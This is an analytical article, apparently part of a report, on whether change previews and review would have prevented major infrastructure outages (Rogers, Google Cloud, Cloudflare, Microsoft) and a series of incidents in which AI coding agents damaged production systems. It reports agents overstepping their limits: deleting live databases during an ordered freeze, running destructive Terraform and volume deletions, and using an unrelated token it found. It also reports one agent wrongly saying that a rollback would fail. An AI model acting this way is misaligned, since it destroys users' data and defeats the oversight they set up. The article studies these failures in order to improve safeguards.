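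At 4:43 am on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, deleted a filter from some of its routers. The core of the network began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours, and many could not call 911. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report written for Canada's telecommunications regulator.

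The routers, called distribution routers, pass directions for reaching other networks to a smaller number of core routers. The filter limited which directions they passed on. While upgrading Rogers' core network, staff removed the filter to clean up the configuration. Without it, the distribution routers passed on everything by default, which was far more data than the core routers could process. Rogers hadn't limited how much routing data a core router would accept, and the core routers crashed.

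The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers rated the first change "High" risk and later ones "Medium". Its risk-rating algorithm took earlier successes into account and rated this change "Low" because the previous phases had gone well. Staff therefore didn't have to examine the change more closely, get more senior approval or test it in a laboratory. Xona Partners call the rating an oversight, because industry practice treats this kind of routing change as high-risk and requires a laboratory test first.

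Five successes would be weak evidence even if all the phases had been identical. If each phase had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about one time in 20. But the phases were different, so the success of the earlier ones was little evidence of how dangerous it was to delete this filter. An agent that splits a project into dozens of small changes could have a long record of successes within a day, and an algorithm like this one would then give its most dangerous step a low risk rating.

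An invented plan for one of the distribution routers might look like this:

```
  ~ resource "router_policy" "routes_to_core" {
      - filter = "old-dns-addresses" -> null
    }

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

This plan is accurate, but it omits the routers' default behaviour. A specialist who knows the default would understand that removing the filter makes the routers send everything. Other reviewers might think the engineer was just removing some old addresses. Rogers's audit of its configuration changes didn't flag the deletion either. A laboratory test might have exposed the problem, but only if the test routers received about as much routing data as the live ones.

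After the network failed, engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They normally reached the routers through that same network, and most of them also relied on Rogers for their phones. The company had to send technicians to remote sites and give them SIM cards from other operators. Staff had also made several changes that night, which made it hard to decide which one to undo.

### Google Cloud: two changes that were harmful only together

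On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services, along with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Meet, began rejecting requests around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each API request is authorised and within the customer's quota. It developed in four steps:

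1. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. No policy then in use triggered the new code, so it never ran during the rollout.
2. On 12 June, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads.
3. The database copied the change to every region within seconds.
4. Service Control tried to read the blank fields. The new code couldn't handle a missing value, so the program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

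Both changes could have had plans, and both plans would probably have looked harmless. The plan for 29 May would have shown a new version of Service Control. The plan for 12 June would have shown a new policy with some empty fields, which a reviewer might have taken to be optional. The reviewer would have seen the danger only by connecting those fields with a flaw in code released two weeks earlier. The absence of problems since that release would also have been misleading, because the flawed code had never run.

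It isn't clear whether a person could have reviewed the policy change. In a preliminary notice, Google (2025) blamed an "invalid automated quota update", which suggests that a program made the change. The full report describes how engineers released the code but doesn't mention any review of the policy data.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the new check within 40, using an emergency switch they had already built for it. But in one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

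Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage also took down its status page. Some customers received no warning because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud. A drift alarm that runs on the system it monitors can fail in the same way.

### Cloudflare, November 2025: a sensible permission change

Cloudflare's network relays traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, it began returning error pages instead of the sites. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions meant to improve security and reliability.

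The database is split across many machines. Users query it through a set of tables called `default`, which reads from underlying tables called `r0`, so they already had indirect access to `r0`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making that access explicit so that each query could run under the user's own account and limits.

The change affected a program in another part of the company. Every five minutes, this program built a file of "features", the visitor traits that a machine learning model uses to detect bots. To build the file, it queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use. Once `r0` became visible, the query returned columns from both sets, including many duplicates.

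Cloudflare sent the enlarged file to its whole network. The software that handled web traffic normally used about 60 features and could load at most 200, so it stopped with an error when it received more than 200. Cloudflare wrote in its summary that the file had doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120. Either the number of features more than doubled, or the figure of 60 counts something different.

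A plan for the permission change would have shown one more grant of access to data that users could already read. A security-minded reviewer would have had good reason to approve it. The danger was in a query that the change didn't touch, perhaps in code the reviewer had never seen. An agent with access to all of the company's code could in principle have searched for such queries, but nothing in the plan would have prompted it to.

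No plan would have covered the feature file itself, because a program produced it 288 times a day. People couldn't have reviewed every version, but a simple program could have counted the features and rejected any file with more than 200. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users.

Engineers at first suspected an attack. They had updated only part of the database, so the program produced a good or bad file depending on which part handled the query, and the network kept recovering and failing. By coincidence, Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down at about the same time. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but the team needed another two hours to become confident about the cause.

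### Cloudflare, February 2026: an empty value that meant "all"

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws the announcement, nobody can reach the customer's service through them. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare's staff used to do it by hand.

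After the November outage, the company started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to make changes safer. One of its aims was to replace risky manual steps with automation. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe how one such replacement went wrong. Engineers wrote a job that would regularly ask Cloudflare's address database which prefixes were awaiting deletion, then delete them. The request looked like this:

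```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The job sent the `pending_delete` filter without a value. The database's API applied the filter only if it had a value, so it returned every prefix. The job then treated them all as prefixes to delete.

The code had passed review and testing, but both focused on the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, and the tests didn't cover the job making changes by itself. The test data was also too unlike the real data to reveal the fault. A reviewer could easily have missed it too, because `prefixes?pending_delete` looks like a request for exactly what the engineers wanted.

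A preview of the job's first run would have been much easier to understand. Cloudflare was announcing 4,306 customer prefixes, so the last line would have read something like "0 to add, 0 to change, 4306 to destroy". Even someone who knew nothing about the code could have questioned that number. But the job fetched the list and began deleting without producing a preview or waiting for approval.

The job's slow pace limited the harm. It started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total. At that rate, about 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn all of them in about three hours and 20 minutes.

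Undoing the deletions took longer than stopping them. Customers could restore many of the prefixes themselves through Cloudflare's website. But for about 300 prefixes, the job had also removed the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again, which they finished at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give a duration of 6 hours and 7 minutes, although the start and end times in their timeline are 5 hours and 7 minutes apart.

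Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the clean-up job was meant to replace a dangerous manual task. The November change also had a protective purpose. In both cases, a reviewer would have been wrong to check the change less carefully because it was meant to improve safety.

### Four more outages

Facebook's outage in October 2021 cut off all its services for about six hours. In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes project management software, accidentally deleted hundreds of customers' sites, and some customers waited up to two weeks to get them back. Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs users to websites and applications, failed in October 2025. The failure disrupted many other services, including Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to Microsoft 365 customers, gives a duration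 of 8 hours and 20 minutes. Microsoft 365 failed again in November 2026, for almost a full day.

| Outage | What changed | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command meant to measure network capacity disconnected the company's data centres from each other | An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | A script meant to delete an old app deleted 883 whole customer sites | Colleagues reviewed the script, but didn't check whether its list identified apps or sites |
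| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Two versions of Microsoft's control software turned valid customer settings into incompatible data | Automatic health checks passed because servers crashed only later |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Unusual conditions exposed a fault in an update from July | Load tests passed, but mostly used weaker hardware |

The notice about Azure Front Door mentions only a "problematic configuration change"; the detail in the table comes from Microsoft's later review. Facebook describes the failed audit in its own account, and Atlassian describes the mistaken list in its own.

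The 2026 outage is the hardest to trace to a single change. The July update affected the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Under heavy load, parts of a program on those servers blocked each other while waiting for the same resource, until the servers ran out of memory and processing power. The problem was worse on machines with many processor cores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer cores.

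Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the fault on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the service could normally have handled all three together. But when a server failed, its traffic moved to other servers, which failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

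Engineers couldn't simply restore the previous version, because the faulty update was months old. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), they spent roughly 15 hours writing and installing a new patch. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day.

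### Sorting the eight outages

A plan would have made the danger obvious in two of the eight cases and shown what looked like a harmless edit in four. In the other two, there would have been no plan to review. The table's last column leaves out timeliness, which failed in every case.

| Outage | What a plan would have shown | Other conditions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious danger** | | |
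| Atlassian | 883 whole sites to delete | Coverage |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Every customer prefix to delete | Coverage, understanding |
| **Apparently harmless edit** | | |
| Rogers | A filter for old addresses removed | Understanding |
| Google Cloud | A policy with some empty fields | Accuracy |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | One more permission | Accuracy |
| Azure Front Door | Valid customer settings | Accuracy |
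| **No plan** | | |
| Facebook | Nothing, because a command isn't an edit to a description | Coverage, accuracy |
| Microsoft 365 | Nothing that covers a shift in traffic or a peak in demand | Coverage, accuracy |

Several of these placements are judgements. Atlassian's script and Cloudflare's clean-up job are in the first group only because they could easily have printed their deletions before making them. Neither actually stopped for a plan, so both would move to the last group if only plans that the operators' procedures would have produced at the time were counted. Google's policy change would also move there if a program wrote it without review. With all three moved, no change would have had a plan that showed an obvious problem, three would have had plans that looked harmless, and five would have had no plan.

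A more generous reading gives the opposite result, with a plan making the danger obvious in five of the eight cases. A specialist might have recognised that deleting Rogers's filter was dangerous, and a careful reviewer might have asked why Google's policy had blank fields. A preview listing every connection that Facebook's command would shut down would also have been alarming.

The Microsoft 365 outage could also belong in a different group. In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed the lost capacity on an unrelated problem from the day before, according to Constantin, but in its final report it blamed planned maintenance. Someone could have written a plan for the maintenance, but it would have shown some servers temporarily going out of service, which looks harmless.

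Under any of these readings, the Cloudflare permission change and the Azure settings would have looked harmless. To see the danger, the approver would have needed to know how another program would respond to the change. A more detailed plan wouldn't have shown this unless it included the results of running the affected software.

Each of the four outages described at length also involved an omission. Rogers removed a filter, Google's policy had blank fields, Cloudflare's query for columns didn't name a set of tables, and its clean-up job left out a value. In three of them, software included everything because a restriction was missing. A reviewer can easily overlook such omissions, as with the missing firewall rules in an earlier section.

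An automatic check could look for some of these gaps. For example, a team could require every deletion request to name its targets, and reject an empty value instead of treating it as "all". That rule would have stopped Cloudflare's clean-up job but not Atlassian's script, because the script's list was complete and valid but named the wrong things to delete.

### Why drift alarms would have stayed silent

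Drift alarms would have helped little in the four main cases, because the harmful state matched the described one. Rogers meant to remove the filter, so the routers matched their new configuration. Cloudflare's database had the permissions its engineers had chosen. Google's servers were reading the faulty policy that its database contained.

Cloudflare's clean-up job changed the address database, which was the official description of which prefixes the network should announce. Machines around the world then updated themselves to match. A tool that continuously restores the described state would have completed the withdrawal, much as Argo CD deleted Skyscanner's services in 2021. An alarm could have caught the change only by comparing the database with an older copy or with a separate record of what customers had requested.

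Engineers learned of these failures from rising error rates, failed tests and services that stopped working. The time they took to find the cause varied widely.

| Outage | Time to find the cause | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 10 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours | 3 hours for most traffic |
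| Rogers | 14 hours | 26 hours |

Google had a switch ready to turn off the code that failed, while Rogers had lost access to the routers it needed to repair. But in all four cases the harm began within about half an hour of the change taking effect, and at Rogers within two minutes, so a daily drift scan would usually have run after the damage, even if there had been drift to report.

### What published outages leave out

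These eight cases show how review can fail, but we can't estimate from them how often it does, because companies rarely publish accounts of outages that their reviewers prevented. If a reviewer at Rogers had noticed the missing filter, the engineer would have restored it and the regulator would have had no outage to investigate.

Very different review systems can therefore leave the same public record. Suppose one group of companies proposes 80 disastrous changes and its reviewers stop 90% of them, while another group proposes 10 and its reviewers stop 20%. Eight changes get through in each group, so someone who reads only the outage reports can't tell the two groups apart.

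The same problem distorts the sorting. If 100 harmful changes all go through a plan, 50 look dangerous, and reviewers stop 95% of those and 20% of the rest, then about 2 or 3 dangerous-looking changes and 40 harmless-looking ones reach production. Only about 6% of the resulting outages would involve an obviously dangerous plan, even though plans exposed half of the harmful changes. So the finding that a plan would have made only two of the eight cases obvious is not evidence that plans expose only a quarter of harmful changes.

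The two obvious cases fit this pattern. Both reached production because the operation deleted things directly, without first giving anyone a list to approve. This suggests that operators could benefit from requiring previews for scripts and scheduled jobs, though two cases are far too few to estimate how much.

These outages are well known because nobody stopped them in time, so choosing them almost guaranteed the finding that timeliness failed in all eight cases. If an engineer had halted Cloudflare's clean-up job after ten prefixes, for example, the result would probably have been a minor incident. Correspondence wasn't the main failure in any of the eight, but the DynamoDB outage in an earlier section shows that a correspondence failure can also cause a disaster.

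The choice of companies also matters, because most of them are very large and serve customers who expect an explanation when something breaks. Their outages often involve software that copies a change around the world within seconds. A small company that loses its only database may never publish a report, though a one-page plan might have made the problem obvious.

Seven of the eight accounts come from the company responsible for the outage, which decides what to include. Xona Partners, an outside firm, wrote the account of the Rogers outage, but it relied mainly on Rogers's answers, and many passages in the public version are blacked out. Early reports can also change, as Microsoft's did within five days.

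Hindsight also affects the sorting, because the dangerous line in a plan is easy to find once the cause of the outage is known. At Rogers, the deleted filter was one of several changes made the same night, and a reviewer would have had no reason to give it special attention.

For a fairer test, researchers could turn each of these eight changes into a realistic plan, mix the plans with many more harmless ones, and ask engineers who don't know the cases to decide which to approve. The researchers would need to count the harmless plans that reviewers rejected as well as the harmful ones they caught, because a reviewer who rejected every plan would catch all eight.

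## What happened when AI agents changed production systems?

As far as the published accounts show, no AI agent took part in those eight outages. AI tools played a part in a series of smaller failures that began in July 2025, and in several cases the person who lost the data has described the failure. Most of the harmful changes never reached a reviewer, so these incidents mainly show whether a team can make an agent use its review process at all.

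### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for members of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. He was using Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

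Lemkin had ordered a freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything. He had also told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", a phrase SFist (2025) quotes from his screenshots. Together, these instructions amount to a plan-then-apply rule. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and its software didn't hold changes back for Lemkin to see first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent still made changes, and there was no plan for the deletion that anyone could have reviewed.

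The agent could reach live data because the app used a single database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He may have thought the agent was experimenting on a copy and seen the freeze as an extra precaution, when it was the only one.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to it. The agent's access to the database and the commands it ran are much stronger evidence.

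Fortune reported that the agent also wrongly told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. According to SaaStr, the agent made this mistake because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Someone who relies on an agent to find out what can be undone might give up on data that still exists.

A drift alarm probably wouldn't have helped. SaaStr describes destructive commands against live data, which would leave the database's settings unchanged. As with the deleted rows in the shop example, an alarm would have had to track the number of records to detect the loss.

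Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production, along with a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Separate databases are the stronger fix because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

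### AWS Cost Explorer: one outage, two explanations

Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in part of China in December 2025. Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about why.

In the newspaper article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting AWS interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's reporting, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, adds that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, though Amazon would normally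 require it.

In its own post, Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also stresses that the event was small, affecting one service in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

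Amazon's post agrees with much of the newspaper's account. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, although it calls this "a coincidence", and that the permissions were too broad. It made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident. The post doesn't mention the most striking part of the newspaper's story, the reported decision to delete the environment.

Both explanations could be true. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and a role with excessive permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, but that doesn't tell us how likely a person would have been to do it. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and the newspaper's sources described two outages, but neither account gives a failure rate.

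The accounts also don't establish whether anyone saw a plan. If Kiro's default setting was on, someone presumably authorised the deletion without seeing the danger. If the engineer had configured Kiro to act without asking, the deletion needed no approval. Either way, a colleague who saw a plan with a deletion and a re-creation in it would have had an obvious reason to ask what customers would use in the meantime.

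Amazon describes its new peer review as being "for production access", so a colleague could approve an engineer's access for the afternoon without seeing what an agent then does with it. Reviewing each change would give more protection, but Amazon doesn't specify in its post which kind of review it introduced.

A drift alarm could have reported the missing environment, but it would have shortened the interruption only if engineers were slow to notice the service had failed. Neither account gives the time they noticed.

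Several employees told the *Financial Times* that a second incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. One senior employee described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first replied that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Its later post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two replies are consistent if something failed on an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS.

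### DataTalks.Club: production mistaken for duplicates

In the DataTalks.Club incident, Terraform itself did the damage. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering, and he teaches Terraform in them. He has told the story twice, first as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and then in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

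On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to give the site its own Terraform setup. He decided to add it to the one that ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Then:

1. Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to create about 100 resources, when he expected five or six.
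2. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so it began applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates of production resources.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. The agent started deleting duplicates through Amazon's command line.
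4. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent had trouble deleting some duplicates one by one. It proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, and he let it go ahead.
6. The course platform went down. Terraform had deleted its database, network and load balancers, and the automated backups had gone with the database.

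The plan in the first step accurately showed what Terraform was about to do, and Grigorev could tell from the number of resources alone that something was wrong. It failed as a safeguard because the apply ran without his approval. With the permission prompts on, he would probably have stopped the apply before Terraform created anything, and there would have been no duplicates to clean up.

He seems not to have read a plan before the destroy command. alexeyondata's timeline describes it as an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform didn't ask for confirmation. Neither account mentions a list of what the command would delete, or whether the agent ever produced the list he had asked for two steps earlier. He approved the agent's argument that Terraform should remove the resources because Terraform had created them. That was reasonable for the duplicates, but by then the state file listed other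 resources.

This incident is the best evidence for plan-then-apply among the five. A destroy plan would have listed the course database by name, and its reader would have been Grigorev, who teaches the tool and knew the database was in use. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked a production state file and run the destroy command by hand, because he knows exactly what it does.

A saved plan would have helped in another way. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it unpacked the archive, Terraform would have rejected that plan as stale, because the old state file had a different lineage from the one Terraform had just created on the new laptop.

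A drift alarm would have added little, because Grigorev learned of the deletion within minutes by refreshing the website, and the backups had already disappeared from his account. He upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's support team found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The main table alone had 1,943,200 rows of coursework.

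Grigorev blames himself for treating planning, applying and destroying "as something that could be delegated". The agent can no longer run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself, and has added deletion protection and separate backups. He considered a pipeline such as Atlantis excessive for a project with one developer, so he alone reviews the changes he asks for. He may share the agent's mistaken assumptions about those changes, as he did when both mistook the state file for a list of duplicates.

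### PocketOS: nine seconds outside any planned path

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

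The agent encountered mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with one API call, which took nine seconds and erased the production database and its backups.

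The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway had something like a plan in a feature called staged changes, which collects edits to a project, shows the differences, and applies nothing until a person deploys them. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledges that the agent bypassed staged changes by calling the API directly. The dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API deleted immediately.

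Requiring the agent to describe its plan might not have prevented the deletion. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, so it might have requested approval to remove a staging volume, and a busy person could easily have agreed. The API call identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". A useful preview would have had to use Railway's records to show that the production database was on that volume.

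In what Crane calls its confession, the agent quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent wrote that it had broken this rule, though the rule didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume, which isn't a git command. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice and that the companies running the APIs have to enforce the limits.

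Crane and Railway disagree about two technical points:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a weaker token? | No, every token had full power | Yes, narrower ones existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Where were the backups? | In the deleted volume | Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |

Railway's second answer fits what happened next. By 27 April it had recovered the data, according to a message from Crane that Tom's Hardware quotes. Railway then changed its API so that it also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that users of the social network X partly blamed PocketOS for giving an agent critical work.

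Crane was publicly asking Railway for help within ten minutes, so even the fastest drift alarm would have alerted him only a few minutes sooner. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have made the incident trivial, because he could have undone the deletion before the rental companies opened on Saturday.

### Amazon's online shop: wrong advice and a skipped approval

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The two best-known incidents had different causes, though news coverage tended to treat all four as a single story about AI.

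Amazon says in its post that the 2 March incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It describes the cause as unrelated to AI, and says its systems allowed one team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Roytburg quotes an earlier version of the explanation, in which Amazon wrote "an agent" where it now writes "an AI tool".

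The outage on 5 March was much more visible. For about six hours, shoppers couldn't check out, see their account details or look up prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Business Insider, which obtained internal documents, reported that the change had skipped the company's formal approval process. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, so the outage on 5 March isn't evidence of how agents behave. It shows that a disastrous change can bypass a company's formal approval process.

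A plan would have been of limited use on 2 March. It could have shown the engineer's change correctly, but the reason for the change was wrong. A reviewer who checked that reason against the same outdated wiki would have found a match. A drift alarm would not have gone off if the engineer had also put the mistaken change in the description.

Amazon's response is also in dispute. Before a meeting about the incidents, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell circulated a briefing note. As reported in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting took place, according to Roytburg, who cites the newspaper's comparison of both versions. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction"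 for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The accounts of what this meant in practice differ:

| Account | Which changes | What engineers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing note, as the *Financial Times* reported it | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Get a more senior engineer to sign off |
| Internal documents, as Business Insider reported them | Changes to 335 critical systems, for 90 days | Get two reviews and document the change |
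| Amazon's post | None specific to engineers who use AI tools | Nothing new |

The row on the 335 systems comes from NDTV, which summarises the Business Insider report and calls the measure a "code safety reset". Failures in these systems directly affect shoppers. Amazon's denial is compatible with this measure, because a rule for particular systems would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with the sign-off rule in the briefing note, unless Amazon dropped that rule or it already existed.

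A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers notice errors independently. If each then has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, there is a 75% chance that at least one will. If both rely on the wiki that misled the AI tool, the chance could be little better than with one reviewer. A second reviewer could not have caught the change behind the 5 March outage, because it skipped review. To block such changes, the pipeline would have to reject any change without a recorded approval.

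### Incidents since April 2026

A more recent case shows that a preview can itself do damage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's account from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands by itself.

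The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a scratch database, called a shadow database, which it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave it the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from outdated files. Two tables disappeared because they weren't in those files. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

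Many teams would let an agent run a comparison without asking because they assume that comparing changes nothing. An approval rule based on the type of command would therefore have allowed this one. The command was dangerous because of the address the agent supplied, and to catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to know what a shadow database is and which address belonged to production. Antipov's remedies include plans, dry runs and checking the changes before a command runs. These are sensible for most commands, but following them could have led the agent to run this same comparison.

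Prisma has acknowledged a related problem with its other commands. Older versions displayed a suggestion to wipe the database whenever the tool couldn't manage its state, and people and later agents did so. Some commands that make a database match the code also delete any data that no longer fits. Developers meant these commands for test databases, but an agent can mistake them for an ordinary way to update a live one.

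In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the fully edited next season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that the agent had access to the production server and deleted the season weeks before its release date. Video files aren't declarative infrastructure, but if the agent had been required to list its deletions first, the list would have been as easy to read as in the DataTalks.Club case.

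Agents shouldn't be blamed for every recent failure. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports technical explanations for a cluster of outages in November 2026, when many people were ready to suspect AI.

### How the five conditions fared

The table applies the five conditions to the main incidents, with Amazon's two retail failures in separate rows. "No preview" means no published account mentions a preview of the harmful change.

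| Incident | Coverage | Accuracy | Understanding | Correspondence | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Failed | No preview | Nothing to review | Nothing approved | Partly met: rollback worked |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Failed, by the *Financial Times* account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Failed, by the same account: 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club | Failed | No preview of the deletion | Failed: owner took production for duplicates | Failed: owner meant only the duplicates | Partly met: restored after 24 hours |
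| PocketOS | Failed | No preview | Nothing to review | Nothing approved | Partly met: restored within about three days |
| Amazon retail, 2 March | Unknown | Unknown | Failed: engineer trusted wrong advice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon retail, 5 March (no known AI role) | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing approved | Failed: about six hours |

Coverage failed in five of the six rows. DataTalks.Club is a borderline case because the owner watched the command run and could have stopped it, but he approved only a sentence of reasoning, without a plan. Some of the other cells are blank because there was no preview that could be accurate or inaccurate, or that anyone could misunderstand. These incidents therefore don't show how well people review agents' plans when they get to read them.

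The three owners who lost databases were also luckier than "partly met" suggests, because none of them had arranged the recovery that saved their data. Lemkin got his back through a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. Grigorev's came from a copy he couldn't see in his own account, and Crane's from backups he didn't know Railway kept.

These are all reported failures, and nobody has published a count of the production changes that agents made successfully over the same period, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The same is true of longer lists, such as *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a company that sells data security, which counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those cases came from 11,750 changes, agents would have failed 1.6% of the time, the same rate that the FCA found for changes at British financial firms in 2019. If they came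 from ten million changes, the rate would be about 0.002%. The true number of failures is also unknown, because a company that can restore deleted data from a backup has little reason to disclose that its agent deleted it.

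## Who can review changes as fast as agents propose them?

Most of the harmful changes in those incidents never reached a reviewer. If a team sends every change through review, somebody has to read all the plans. Suppose ten agents work on the shop's infrastructure and each proposes 20 changes a day. One reviewer working eight hours without breaks would have 2.4 minutes for each of the 200 plans.

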